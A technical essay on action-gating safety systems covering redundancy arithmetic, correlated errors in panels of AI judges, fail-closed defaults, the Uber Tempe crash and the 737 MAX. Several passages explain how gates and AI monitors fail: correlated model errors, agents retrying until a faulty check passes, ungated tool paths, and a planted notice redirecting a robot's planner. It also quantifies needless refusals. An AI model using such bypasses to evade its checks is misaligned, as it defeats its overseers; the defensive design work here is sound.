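In the notation plant engineers use for voting, "two-out-of-three" means that two of three devices must vote for a shutdown before it happens (Kenexis, *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting*, 2018). A gate refuses an action instead of shutting down a plant, so the all-must-pass rule is one-out-of-N, since one failed check is enough to refuse.

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a hazard and a 1% chance of a spurious trip, and the channels fail independently. The chance of a miss is then:

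- one-of-two: 0.01² = 0.01%, because both channels have to miss
- two-of-two: 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, because one miss is enough to prevent a refusal
- two-of-three: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%, because at least two have to miss

One-of-two voting misses fewer real hazards than two-of-two but causes more spurious trips. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of two safety valves on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so protection is lost only if both fail, but either can also close by mistake and shut down the plant. In general, if M of N votes are needed to refuse an action, a miss requires N − M + 1 channels to wrongly withhold their votes, and a spurious trip requires M channels to wrongly vote for refusal. Two-of-three is popular because both numbers are two, so it tolerates either kind of error in one channel.

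A sensor fault can stay hidden until the next test, which makes redundancy slightly less effective than these figures suggest. If the chance that a channel has failed rises steadily from zero to 2% between tests, it averages 1%, but its square averages 0.013%, more than the 0.01% found by squaring the average. The refining magazine PTQ (2024) gives 0.013% for one-of-two and 0.04% for two-of-three on this basis. It offers the formulas only for comparing arrangements and warns against using them for safety calculations.

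### Faults that channels share

This arithmetic assumes that channels fail independently, but channels in the same machine rarely do. The common-cause share, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also affects the other channels. The simplest model assumes that such a cause disables all the channels at once.

If 5% of a channel's failures have causes shared with the other channels, its 1% chance of missing a hazard consists of 0.05% from shared causes and 0.95% from its own faults. With two-of-three voting, separate faults cause a miss in about 0.027% of cases and shared causes in 0.05%. The 5% of failures with shared causes therefore account for about two thirds of the total miss rate of 0.077%. The table assumes the same share for spurious trips.

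| Arrangement | Misses, independent | Misses, 5% shared | Spurious trips, independent | Spurious trips, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One-of-two | 0.01% | 0.059% | 1.99% | 1.94% |
| Two-of-two | 1.99% | 1.94% | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.077% | 0.03% | 0.077% |

Adding more channels cannot bring the miss rate below 0.05%. Adding a third channel to the one-of-two arrangement, so that any one of three can refuse, lowers the rate only from 0.059% to 0.050%. The safety consultancy exida notes that shared faults reduce each arrangement's main advantage, making misses more common for one-of-two and spurious trips more common for two-of-two.

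For equipment that runs continuously, Ye gives the rate of spurious trips in a two-of-three system as

6·(1 − β)²·λ²·R + β·λ

where λ is each channel's rate of false signals and R is the repair time. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and takes three days to repair. Two separate faults would then overlap and cause a trip about once in 2,200 years. With a 5% share, common causes would do so once in 200 years. Engineers often drop the first term because it is so small.

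The true share may be well above 5%. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggested shares of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. For the transmitters that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, they suggested 15% instead of 6%. At 15%, the two-of-three arrangement would miss 0.17% of hazards, almost six times the figure for independent channels. Shares also varied widely between installations, so an average may not suit a particular plant.

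Using a single β is also a simplification, because the effect of a shared fault depends on how many channels it disables. A fault that disables two of three sensors defeats a two-of-three vote, but if one vote is enough to refuse an action, the third sensor can still stop it. The method in SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* therefore adjusts β for each voting arrangement.

A single cause can make several sensors give similar wrong readings. In 2008, an Airbus A320 on a test flight stalled and fell into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Water got into two of them and froze. Code7700's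 *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, which quotes the official investigation, gives their stuck readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both plausible for cruising flight.

The sensors were only part of the cause, as investigators also blamed improvised test procedures. But in a two-of-three vote, two frozen sensors that agree would outvote a third that works. Comparing the readings would not have exposed the fault either. A system that relies on a single sensor, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, has no second reading to compare. Sensors of different types, cleaned and calibrated on different occasions, are less likely to fail together.

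### Panels of AI reviewers

For software agents and semantic hazards, the channels may be language models that each judge whether an action is safe. Their errors overlap far more than those of most sensors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five small open models by prompting each model in two different ways. They asked the judges which of two answers was better, measured the correlation ρ between their errors, and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

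n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

The average of n correlated votes is as uncertain as the average of n_eff independent ones. With a correlation of ρ = 0.21, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation would never raise n_eff above 1/ρ, or about 5.

Better models still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On a second dataset, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while individually they averaged 71%.

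*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine models from seven families, which were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges in the main test. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A gate that treats a unanimous verdict as near-certain would therefore be badly overconfident.

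A majority can also outvote the best reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, correlations were about the same between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number to 3.8, but on the first dataset the mixed panel's majority was less accurate than the majority of the three strong models alone.

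These studies tested judgements about text, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a gate on actions. The results are still a good reason to measure how often reviewers fail together before relying on their votes.

### The cost of requiring every check

Each check added to an all-must-pass gate is another opportunity for a false refusal. If ten independent checks each refuse 0.5% of safe actions, the gate refuses

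1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%

of them. An agent that has to pass this gate 50 times would finish only about 8% of its tasks without a needless refusal. To keep the combined rate at 0.5%, each check would need a rate of about 0.05%. If the false refusals overlap, the total is lower. In the extreme case where all ten checks stop the same safe actions, it is only 0.5%.

Loosening every check would reduce the false refusals but let more hazards through. It is better to have several channels vote on each hazard and to allow the action only if every hazard's check passes. Suppose each of the ten checks uses three channels instead of one and refuses when at least two of them indicate danger. If each channel falsely refuses 0.5% of safe actions, and 5% of those false refusals have a cause that affects all three channels, each check refuses about 0.032% of safe actions and the ten together refuse about 0.32%.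 The change also reduces misses.

Tripling sensors adds expense, weight and processing time, so engineers may reserve it for the checks that cause the most needless stops. Redundancy also helps much less with panels of language models, because the models make many of the same errors. For some checks, it is better to improve the detector or, if the hazard is unlikely and minor, remove the check.

### When a check returns no answer

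A check can also end without a result if a sensor is disconnected or a reading is too old. In an all-must-pass gate, an unknown result should count as a failure, for the same reason that a missed deadline counts as a refusal. Zabolotnii's rule gives each check three possible values (pass, fail and unknown) and permits the action only if every applicable check passes.

If the software counts a missing risk signal as zero in a weighted score, disconnecting a detector lowers the total and makes the action look safer. The score should instead use the highest value the missing signal could have, or the gate should refuse the action until the signal returns.

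When channels vote, counting an unknown as a vote to refuse or to permit changes how many of the remaining channels must vote to refuse. Suppose refusal takes two votes out of three, and one channel reports that it is broken. If the broken channel counts as a vote to refuse, either of the other two can trigger a refusal alone (one-of-two), which gives 0.01% misses and 2% spurious trips. If it counts as a vote to permit, both of the others must vote to refuse, which gives 2% misses and 0.01% spurious trips. For a dangerous hazard, the broken channel should count as a vote to refuse. Ye describes plants where a detected fault counts as a trip signal, which adds the rate of such faults to each channel's rate of false signals. Quick repairs limit how long the plant runs with the higher rate of spurious trips.

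Many unknowns have temporary causes, such as a lost network message, so the gate can measure again if its latency budget allows. Zabolotnii's design limits the number of retries so that an agent cannot keep trying until a faulty check happens to pass. Once the retries run out, the system has to ask a human, wait in a safe state or stop.

A check that doesn't apply is different from one with an unknown result. A robot carrying nothing has no load to weigh, so stopping it from moving would be pointless. But somebody could also mark a broken scale as "not applicable" to keep the robot working, so Zabolotnii lets the gate skip a check only if the written policy already states when that check doesn't apply and why.

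## What happens when the gate refuses

The last premise of the safety argument is that a refusal leaves the system safe. This is true of a metal press between strokes. If the gate refuses the next stroke, the ram stays up and can't crush anyone, however long the refusal lasts. If the gate refuses a payment, the money stays in the account and the gate can release it later. Both systems have a safe resting state, where they can remain without doing anything.

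An aircraft in flight has no safe state it can hold indefinitely. Circling in clear air is a good fallback, but only while the fuel lasts. A car in fast traffic can stop, but stopping may be dangerous. Suppose it stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where drivers behind can see only 80 m ahead. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 m to stop, and would hit the car at about 20 m/s.

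Software can also lack a resting state. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer orders to a new database table, and the website already saves new orders there. If the gate refuses to let the agent continue after 600,000 orders, the old table lacks the newest orders and the new one lacks 400,000 old ones. Running the whole migration as one database transaction avoids this, because a refusal then restores the original state. If the migration is too large for that, the gate should review the complete plan, including the steps for reversing it, before any orders move.

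A fallback that uses fuel or battery charge needs a reserve. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, describe a programming framework that puts Simplex-style gates around a robot's untrusted software. One of these gates lands a drone when

b − c < L

where b is the present charge, c is the most charge that any commands could use in two checking periods, and L is the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. If landing takes 12% of the battery and two periods can use at most 1%, the drone starts to land when its charge falls below 13%. The rule is overcautious near the ground, but engineers can work out L before the flight.

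### Fail-closed and fail-open

Sometimes a gate cannot reach a decision, for example because a sensor has failed or a remote reviewer has not answered. A fail-closed gate then refuses the action, and a fail-open gate permits it. The terms describe the gate rather than the equipment it controls. For example, if a fail-closed gate refuses a command to open a relief valve, the pressure keeps rising.

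The main argument for failing closed is that when the gate fails, nothing has shown the action to be safe. Failing closed also gives an attacker less reason to disable the gate, whereas anyone who can overload a fail-open gate can get every action through. Faults are also obvious when a gate fails closed because the system stops working, while a fail-open gate can stay broken for weeks and everything will appear normal.

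The argument for failing open is that refusals also do harm. If a hospital's medicine cabinets depend on a fail-closed gate, a server fault can leave patients without treatment, and so can an attacker who overloads the server. The objection to failing closed is strongest for emergency actions, such as braking for a pedestrian or unlocking a fire exit, because refusing one can cause an injury within seconds.

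When a measurement is missing, the rule for setting thresholds can still be applied, with the average risk for actions of that type as the best estimate. If one in 1,000 is harmful, permitting the action is better on average when the harm is less than 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. The gate might therefore permit a web search but refuse to delete a database. During an attack, however, the average may be far too low, because the attacker may have disabled the gate just before attempting something harmful.

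*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots whose planner is a language model. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects and places, along with limits and an expiry time. The gate checks every proposed action against the mission, a separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both accept. The design fails closed, so if a required detail is missing or ambiguous, the robot must reject the action or ask for clarification.

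In one paper's example, a robot carrying medicine to Station 101 detects a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The planner may propose the new destination, but the gate refuses it until the operator signs a new mission. Refusing is right if the notice is false or outdated, but if the notice is genuine and nobody responds, the medicine doesn't arrive. The paper's security proofs cover unauthorized actions but don't guarantee that the robot will remain available.

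*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's AI assistant drafting a reply to a patient who has reported a possible side effect and wants to know whether to keep taking a new medicine. A safety model returns a score and its uncertainty. The surrounding system adds a measure of how little reviewers have checked this type of case. If either the uncertainty or this measure is too high, the gate withholds the reply and sends it for review, even if the score is good.

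A patient with a severe allergic reaction can't wait for a review, even though withholding doubtful medical advice is sensible. The hospital could pre-approve a fixed message that tells patients when to call an ambulance, and send it immediately while a clinician reviews the personal reply. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that they don't yet have empirical evidence for all the intended uses of their design.

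### The Tempe crash

A gate that withheld emergency braking contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes how an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel.

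The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification or event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object, stationary, outside the path |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, stationary, outside the path |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, stationary, outside the path |
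| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the path; steering can no longer avoid it, and braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

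Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist.

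After that second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Together, these rules withheld hard braking when it was most necessary. If an obstacle stays in place, waiting increases the braking required. At 20 m/s, a car 26.7 m from an obstacle has to brake at 7.5 m/s², just enough to count as an emergency. One second later it is 6.7 m away and would have to brake at 30 m/s², far more than an ordinary car can achieve. Unless the obstacle moved or the operator intervened, the suppression therefore ended in a collision that the software treated as unavoidable.

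The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when suppression began. Braking immediately from a steady 43.2 mph, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 35 mph. The reduction is small because the limit of 5 m/s³ makes the braking force build up slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at roughly 23 mph, with about a third of the energy of an impact at 39 mph. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

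The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre might be reasonable in an experimental system likely to produce false alarms. But it found that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also criticized Uber for disabling the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber had disabled them because its radar used the same frequencies as the Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems.

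Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 s before the original impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

Uber's fallback in an emergency was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before the crash and looked up 1 s before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It also found that Uber had done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. A few months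 before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also found that the pedestrian's crossing broke Arizona law and that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and kept Volvo's safety systems on. The new software braked without waiting, even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression. This is encouraging, but Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show how often the software would brake needlessly at 45 mph.

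A gate can allow moderate braking while the system checks an alarm. Braking at 3 m/s² during the one-second check would have slowed the car by almost 7 mph, and the car could have sped up again if the alarm had been false. A moderate first response makes sense whenever waiting is dangerous and the response is easy to reverse.

### What to do after a refusal

The default when the gate cannot decide should depend on the action:

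| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| A robot reads a shelf label | Permit and log |
| A robot enters a restricted room | Refuse and ask a supervisor |
| An agent deletes a database table | Refuse |
| A robot brakes for a person | Permit immediately |

Chepuri and Srivastava's gate sorts actions by risk to decide how many people must approve them. Moving along a public corridor may need approval from one operator, entering a restricted area may need an operator and a supervisor, and disabling a safety interlock may need a set number of people from a larger group. The planner can't lower an action's risk class by describing it differently, because trusted software first converts each proposal into a standard form. Engineers could use the same classes to set the default for each action during an outage, although Chepuri and Srivastava don't propose failing open.

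If low-risk actions fail open, the system should log each one for later review. In *AuthGuard-R*, each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. The system also periodically signs the latest hash or stores it elsewhere, so that replacing the whole log can be detected. But logging an action doesn't undo it, so only actions that are easy to undo should fail open. Their number also needs a limit, because small risks add up.

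Emergency actions need a way to run without waiting for the gate, because even a working gate may take too long to approve them. Engineers can authorize a small set in advance, such as braking, hovering or unlocking an exit, and let a simple, independent controller carry them out. The request has to come from a trusted sensor or an authenticated person. If a planner could declare an emergency itself, anyone able to mislead it could bypass the gate.

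Each emergency action also needs its own conditions for use. Letting go of an object may free a trapped hand, but it would be dangerous if the robot were holding a pan of hot oil. Landing may save a drone with a failing battery, but it could endanger people if the drone is above a motorway. Engineers should therefore test each action in the situations where the robot might need it and choose an alternative for those where it would do harm.

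A gate that depends on a remote reviewer needs a plan for long outages. If an agent proposes 50 actions and each request to a broken reviewer times out after 2 s, the agent waits 100 s in total. A circuit breaker stops sending requests after several timeouts in a row. With a limit of three, the agent waits only 6 s before the system switches to its fallback. After a set interval, such as a minute, the breaker sends one test request and restores normal checks if the reviewer responds.

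The circuit breaker must not treat a timeout as approval for a dangerous action. While the reviewer is unavailable, a software agent might keep reading files but refuse to change them. A robot should stay in its fallback instead of stopping and starting at every timeout.

Retries need a limit, since repeated attempts can eventually get a faulty action past a check. The gate should retry a check that returned no answer, but after a clear refusal the agent should have to change its proposal or provide new evidence. *AuthGuard-R* helps by returning a reason for each refusal, such as an expired mission or an object outside the permitted set. Someone has to renew an expired mission, but the planner may be able to choose a permitted object on its own.

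Escalating a decision to a human works only if the person can answer in time. The alert, the person's decision and the resulting action must all fit in the time before harm occurs, with enough left to start the fallback if nobody answers. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 s before impact, too late for anyone to prevent the crash. By contrast, a refused database deletion can usually wait hours for an answer.

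Reviewers also need enough capacity. If a review takes two minutes, one person can handle 30 cases an hour. If the gate sends 40, the queue grows by ten every hour, and after an eight-hour shift a new case waits more than two and a half hours. Malomgré and Simoens use automated agents to sort and prioritize the queue, which gets urgent cases reviewed sooner, but the gate still needs a default for when time runs out. An approval that arrives late should apply only if the situation hasn't changed. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend tying each approval to a specific action and letting it expire quickly.

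### Chattering near the threshold

After a refusal, the system has to decide when to resume normal operation. If it uses the same threshold to enter fallback and to leave it, small changes in a measurement can make it switch rapidly between the two modes. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out equipment and can make the system unstable even when each mode's controller is stable on its own.

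Hysteresis prevents much of the repeated switching between normal operation and the fallback by using separate thresholds for leaving normal operation and returning to it. A minimum dwell time also requires the system to stay in the fallback for a set period before it can return.

Suppose a warehouse robot is following another, and its fallback is to slow down until the gap grows. With a single threshold, the robot uses the fallback whenever the measured gap is below 1.00 m. With hysteresis, it enters the fallback below 1.00 m but leaves only at 1.15 m or more. In the last column of the table, the robot must also stay in the fallback for at least 0.5 s.

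| Time | Measured gap | Single threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.04 m | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 0.1 s | 0.98 m | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 0.2 s | 1.02 m | Normal | Fallback | Fallback |
| 0.3 s | 0.97 m | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 0.4 s | 1.16 m | Normal | Normal | Fallback |
| 0.5 s | 0.99 m | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
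| 0.6 s | 1.03 m | Normal | Fallback | Fallback |
| 0.7 s | 1.08 m | Normal | Fallback | Fallback |
| 0.8 s | 1.17 m | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 0.9 s | 1.21 m | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Switches | | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Two thresholds remove the flips caused by small errors, but the stray reading of 1.16 m still returns the robot to normal operation too early. The dwell time prevents this. A dwell time with a single threshold would also give only two switches here, but the robot would return at 0.6 s with a margin of only 3 cm, and the next small error could send it back. The drawback of using both methods is that the robot spends seven cycles in the fallback instead of three.

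The distance between the thresholds should depend on the measurement noise. If the standard error is 0.05 m and the robot's true gap stays at 1.00 m, a measurement must be off by three standard errors to reach the return threshold, so most errors no longer cause a switch. Dwell time should only delay the return to normal operation. A minimum time in normal operation might prevent the system from entering the fallback when it needs to.

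*SOTER* has a formal version of this idea. Desai and colleagues define a safe set and, inside it, a smaller "safer" set. The gate checks the state once per period, Δ. It switches to the fallback if any possible commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ, and returns control only when the state is in the safer set. The design has to meet three conditions:

1. From any safe state, the fallback keeps the system safe.
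2. From any safe state, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ.
3. From any state in the safer set, no commands can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The second condition ensures that the system returns to normal operation, because at least one check will find it in the safer set. The third makes the return safe even if the complex controller immediately gives the worst possible commands, because the next check comes after Δ, which leaves another Δ for the fallback to take control. The system therefore spends at least one full period in normal operation after each return.

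Suppose a drone can lose up to 4 m of spare distance per second and the gate runs every 0.15 s. The drone can lose 1.2 m in two periods, so the gate switches to the fallback when less than 1.2 m remains. The safer set has to start at 1.2 m or more. If it starts at exactly 1.2 m, the drone could be back in the fallback after one period. Starting it at 1.8 m guarantees at least two periods of normal operation, because the drone can lose only 0.6 m before the next check and will still have at least 1.2 m left.

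For their drone's flight controller, Desai and colleagues used the largest safer set that the third condition allows, so the thresholds for leaving the faster controller and returning to it are the same. They note that a larger safer set lets the faster controller run more often but can increase switching. Their battery gate has a much wider gap between its thresholds because it returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

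On a short test course, the drone took an average of 10 s with the unverified controller alone, 24 s with the safe controller alone, and 14 s when the gate switched between them. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the unverified software was in control more than 96% of the time, and the fallback prevented 109 potential failures. The drone still crashed 34 times. Each time, the gate had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback program soon enough. The safety proof assumes that every program runs on schedule. Desai and colleagues expected that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee that schedule, would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tested one.

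## How the gate itself fails and how failures are found

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that every outward action passes through the gate. The gate must also be working when the action arrives. Either condition can fail unnoticed, because a gate that permits everything looks exactly like a working one as long as every proposed action is safe.

### Paths around the gate

Every action must pass the check, a rule security engineers call complete mediation. The rule usually fails because a second route to the machine bypasses the gate. A warehouse robot's motors may take commands from the planner through the gate, but also directly from a joystick that technicians use for repairs. A software agent may have a gated database tool and an ungated command line that can change the same database. An agent's test actions can likewise reach real systems if somebody leaves an internet connection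 open on a test network that is meant to be isolated.

A rarely used bypass can let through more harmful actions than the gate's own errors do. Suppose the gate misses 1 in 1,000 of the harmful actions it checks, and 1% of harmful actions take a path without a gate. About 1.1% of harmful actions then get through, which is eleven times the gate's miss rate. Improving the gate cannot bring the figure below 1%.

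If an action appears in the machine's own log with no matching decision in the gate's log, this suggests that the action bypassed the gate. Comparing the logs reveals only bypass routes that have already been used, so it is better to close the others in advance. For example, only the gate should hold the database password or have a connection to the motors. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* applies this principle to the switch between an aircraft's complex controller and its fallback. The switch may take instructions only from the safety monitor, and exactly one source must supply the output at all times.

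People sometimes bypass the gate on purpose. Maintenance staff may need to move a robot while its distance sensor is disconnected, and may then forget to restore the gate. An override should therefore expire automatically, and the robot should move slowly and show a warning light while the override is active.

A system can also leave the conditions that the gate covers. The ASTM standard defines coverage as the overlap between the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which the fallback can correct it. Suppose engineers have shown that a robot's monitor works in good light at up to 2 m/s, and that its brakes work on dry floors at up to 1.5 m/s. The gate covers only dry, well-lit floors at up to 1.5 m/s. In a wet aisle, the gate still checks every command, but nobody has shown that the brakes work there. The standard requires designers to keep the system within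 its coverage.

### When the gate crashes

When the gate crashes, the effect depends on what the robot does when it receives no signal. If the motors run unless the gate sends a stop signal, the robot keeps driving without protection. If the motors need a new permit from the gate every 100 ms, the robot stops. Shutdown valves in chemical plants often use the second design, in which an electric current holds the valve open and a power failure closes it.

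A permit can also get stuck. If the gate writes "permitted" to a shared memory location and then freezes, the motor controller may read the same permit for hours. Each permit should therefore carry a number that increases every cycle, and the motor controller should stop the robot if the number stays the same. The decision code itself has to produce this number, because a separate timer could keep increasing it after the decision code had frozen.

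A lack of refusals can reveal a crashed gate, but only if the gate normally refuses actions often. If a working gate refuses an average of 40 actions a day, a whole day without a refusal almost certainly means a fault. If it refuses an average of one a month, and the refusals are independent, about 37% of months will have none even when the gate is working.

The fallback can fail too. In simulated flights by Desai and colleagues, it sometimes started too late to save the drone. The ASTM standard requires the fallback to have output available the moment the monitor selects it, and recommends that the fallback report when it cannot provide output. With that warning, a drone could land while its normal controller still works.

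### Wrong input: the Boeing 737 MAX

A gate with working software can still do harm if its input is wrong. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that Boeing added to make the aircraft's handling meet certification rules. MCAS compared a metric with a threshold and acted on the result, so a gate could fail in the same ways. It was not strictly a gate, because it did not permit or refuse commands.

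The FAA (2020) explains the original design. The MAX has larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which affect how it pitches at a high angle of attack. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when three conditions held:

1. The autopilot was off.
2. The flaps were fully retracted.
3. The measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with the aircraft's speed.

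One command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes just over nine seconds.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's official investigation of the first crash, explains that the left and right flight computers alternated running MCAS from flight to flight, each using the sensor on its own side. A faulty sensor could therefore affect MCAS on one flight but not the next.

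On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Keneally reported in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (2019) that technicians had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before. A workshop had miscalibrated the replacement during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. The flight recorder shows that the left and right sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees.

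The aircraft's computers nevertheless labelled the false readings as valid. According to the FAA, the unit that processes the sensor's signal can detect an electrical fault, such as a broken circuit, but not a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor. A gate that accepts any reading marked "valid" has the same weakness.

The crew should have received an alert that the sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. KNKT found that the missing alert had made it harder for the maintenance engineer to trace the fault after the previous flight. The crew of that flight had the same problem and landed safely after switching off the stabilizer's electric motor.

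The pilots of Flight 610 had no information about MCAS in their manuals or training. They could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset it. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued another nose-down command. The designers had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim. Each command moved the stabilizer from its current position, so the movements added up when pilots made only partial corrections.

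Near the end of the flight, MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units (lower numbers mean more nose-down trim). The first officer's correction raised it only to 3.6. At that rate, three activations would take the trim from 5.4 units to zero, the full nose-down position. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds while the aircraft kept descending.

MCAS also suspended an older safeguard. On other 737s, pulling the control column back stops the stabilizer motor from pushing the nose down. MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active.

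The crew were the fallback, but the faulty sensor also made their job harder by setting off a stall warning and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds and had not considered repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. KNKT also identified problems with the crew's coordination and the airline's handling of earlier faults, so the design was not the only cause.

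After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its crew, too, had been unable to manage the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The two accidents killed 346 people, as Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and later required changes to the design:

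| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
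| The disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | Every aircraft has a working alert |
| A flight computer fault could move the stabilizer | A monitor compares the two computers and stops wrong commands |

Boeing chose a 5.5-degree threshold because healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can give different readings in normal flight. The 21-degree difference on Flight 610 would have kept the revised MCAS off. Comparing the sensors would not detect a fault if both were wrong by similar amounts, like the frozen sensors in the Airbus accident near Perpignan.

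Boeing and the FAA found the last weakness in the table during a wider review of the system. It was an extremely unlikely computer fault that required quick action by the pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, also extended its review from MCAS to the entire flight control system. Investigating only the fault behind the accidents would have missed the computer fault.

### Wrong thresholds

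A gate can pass an unsafe action even when its sensor is accurate, because the threshold is in different units or out of date. The warehouse robot needs 0.95 m of clearance at 1.2 m/s. If a new sensor reports centimetres but the threshold is in metres, an obstacle 40 cm away produces a reading of 40, which passes. If an upgrade raises the robot's speed to 2.4 m/s and nobody changes the threshold, the gate still accepts 0.95 m when the robot needs 2.6 m.

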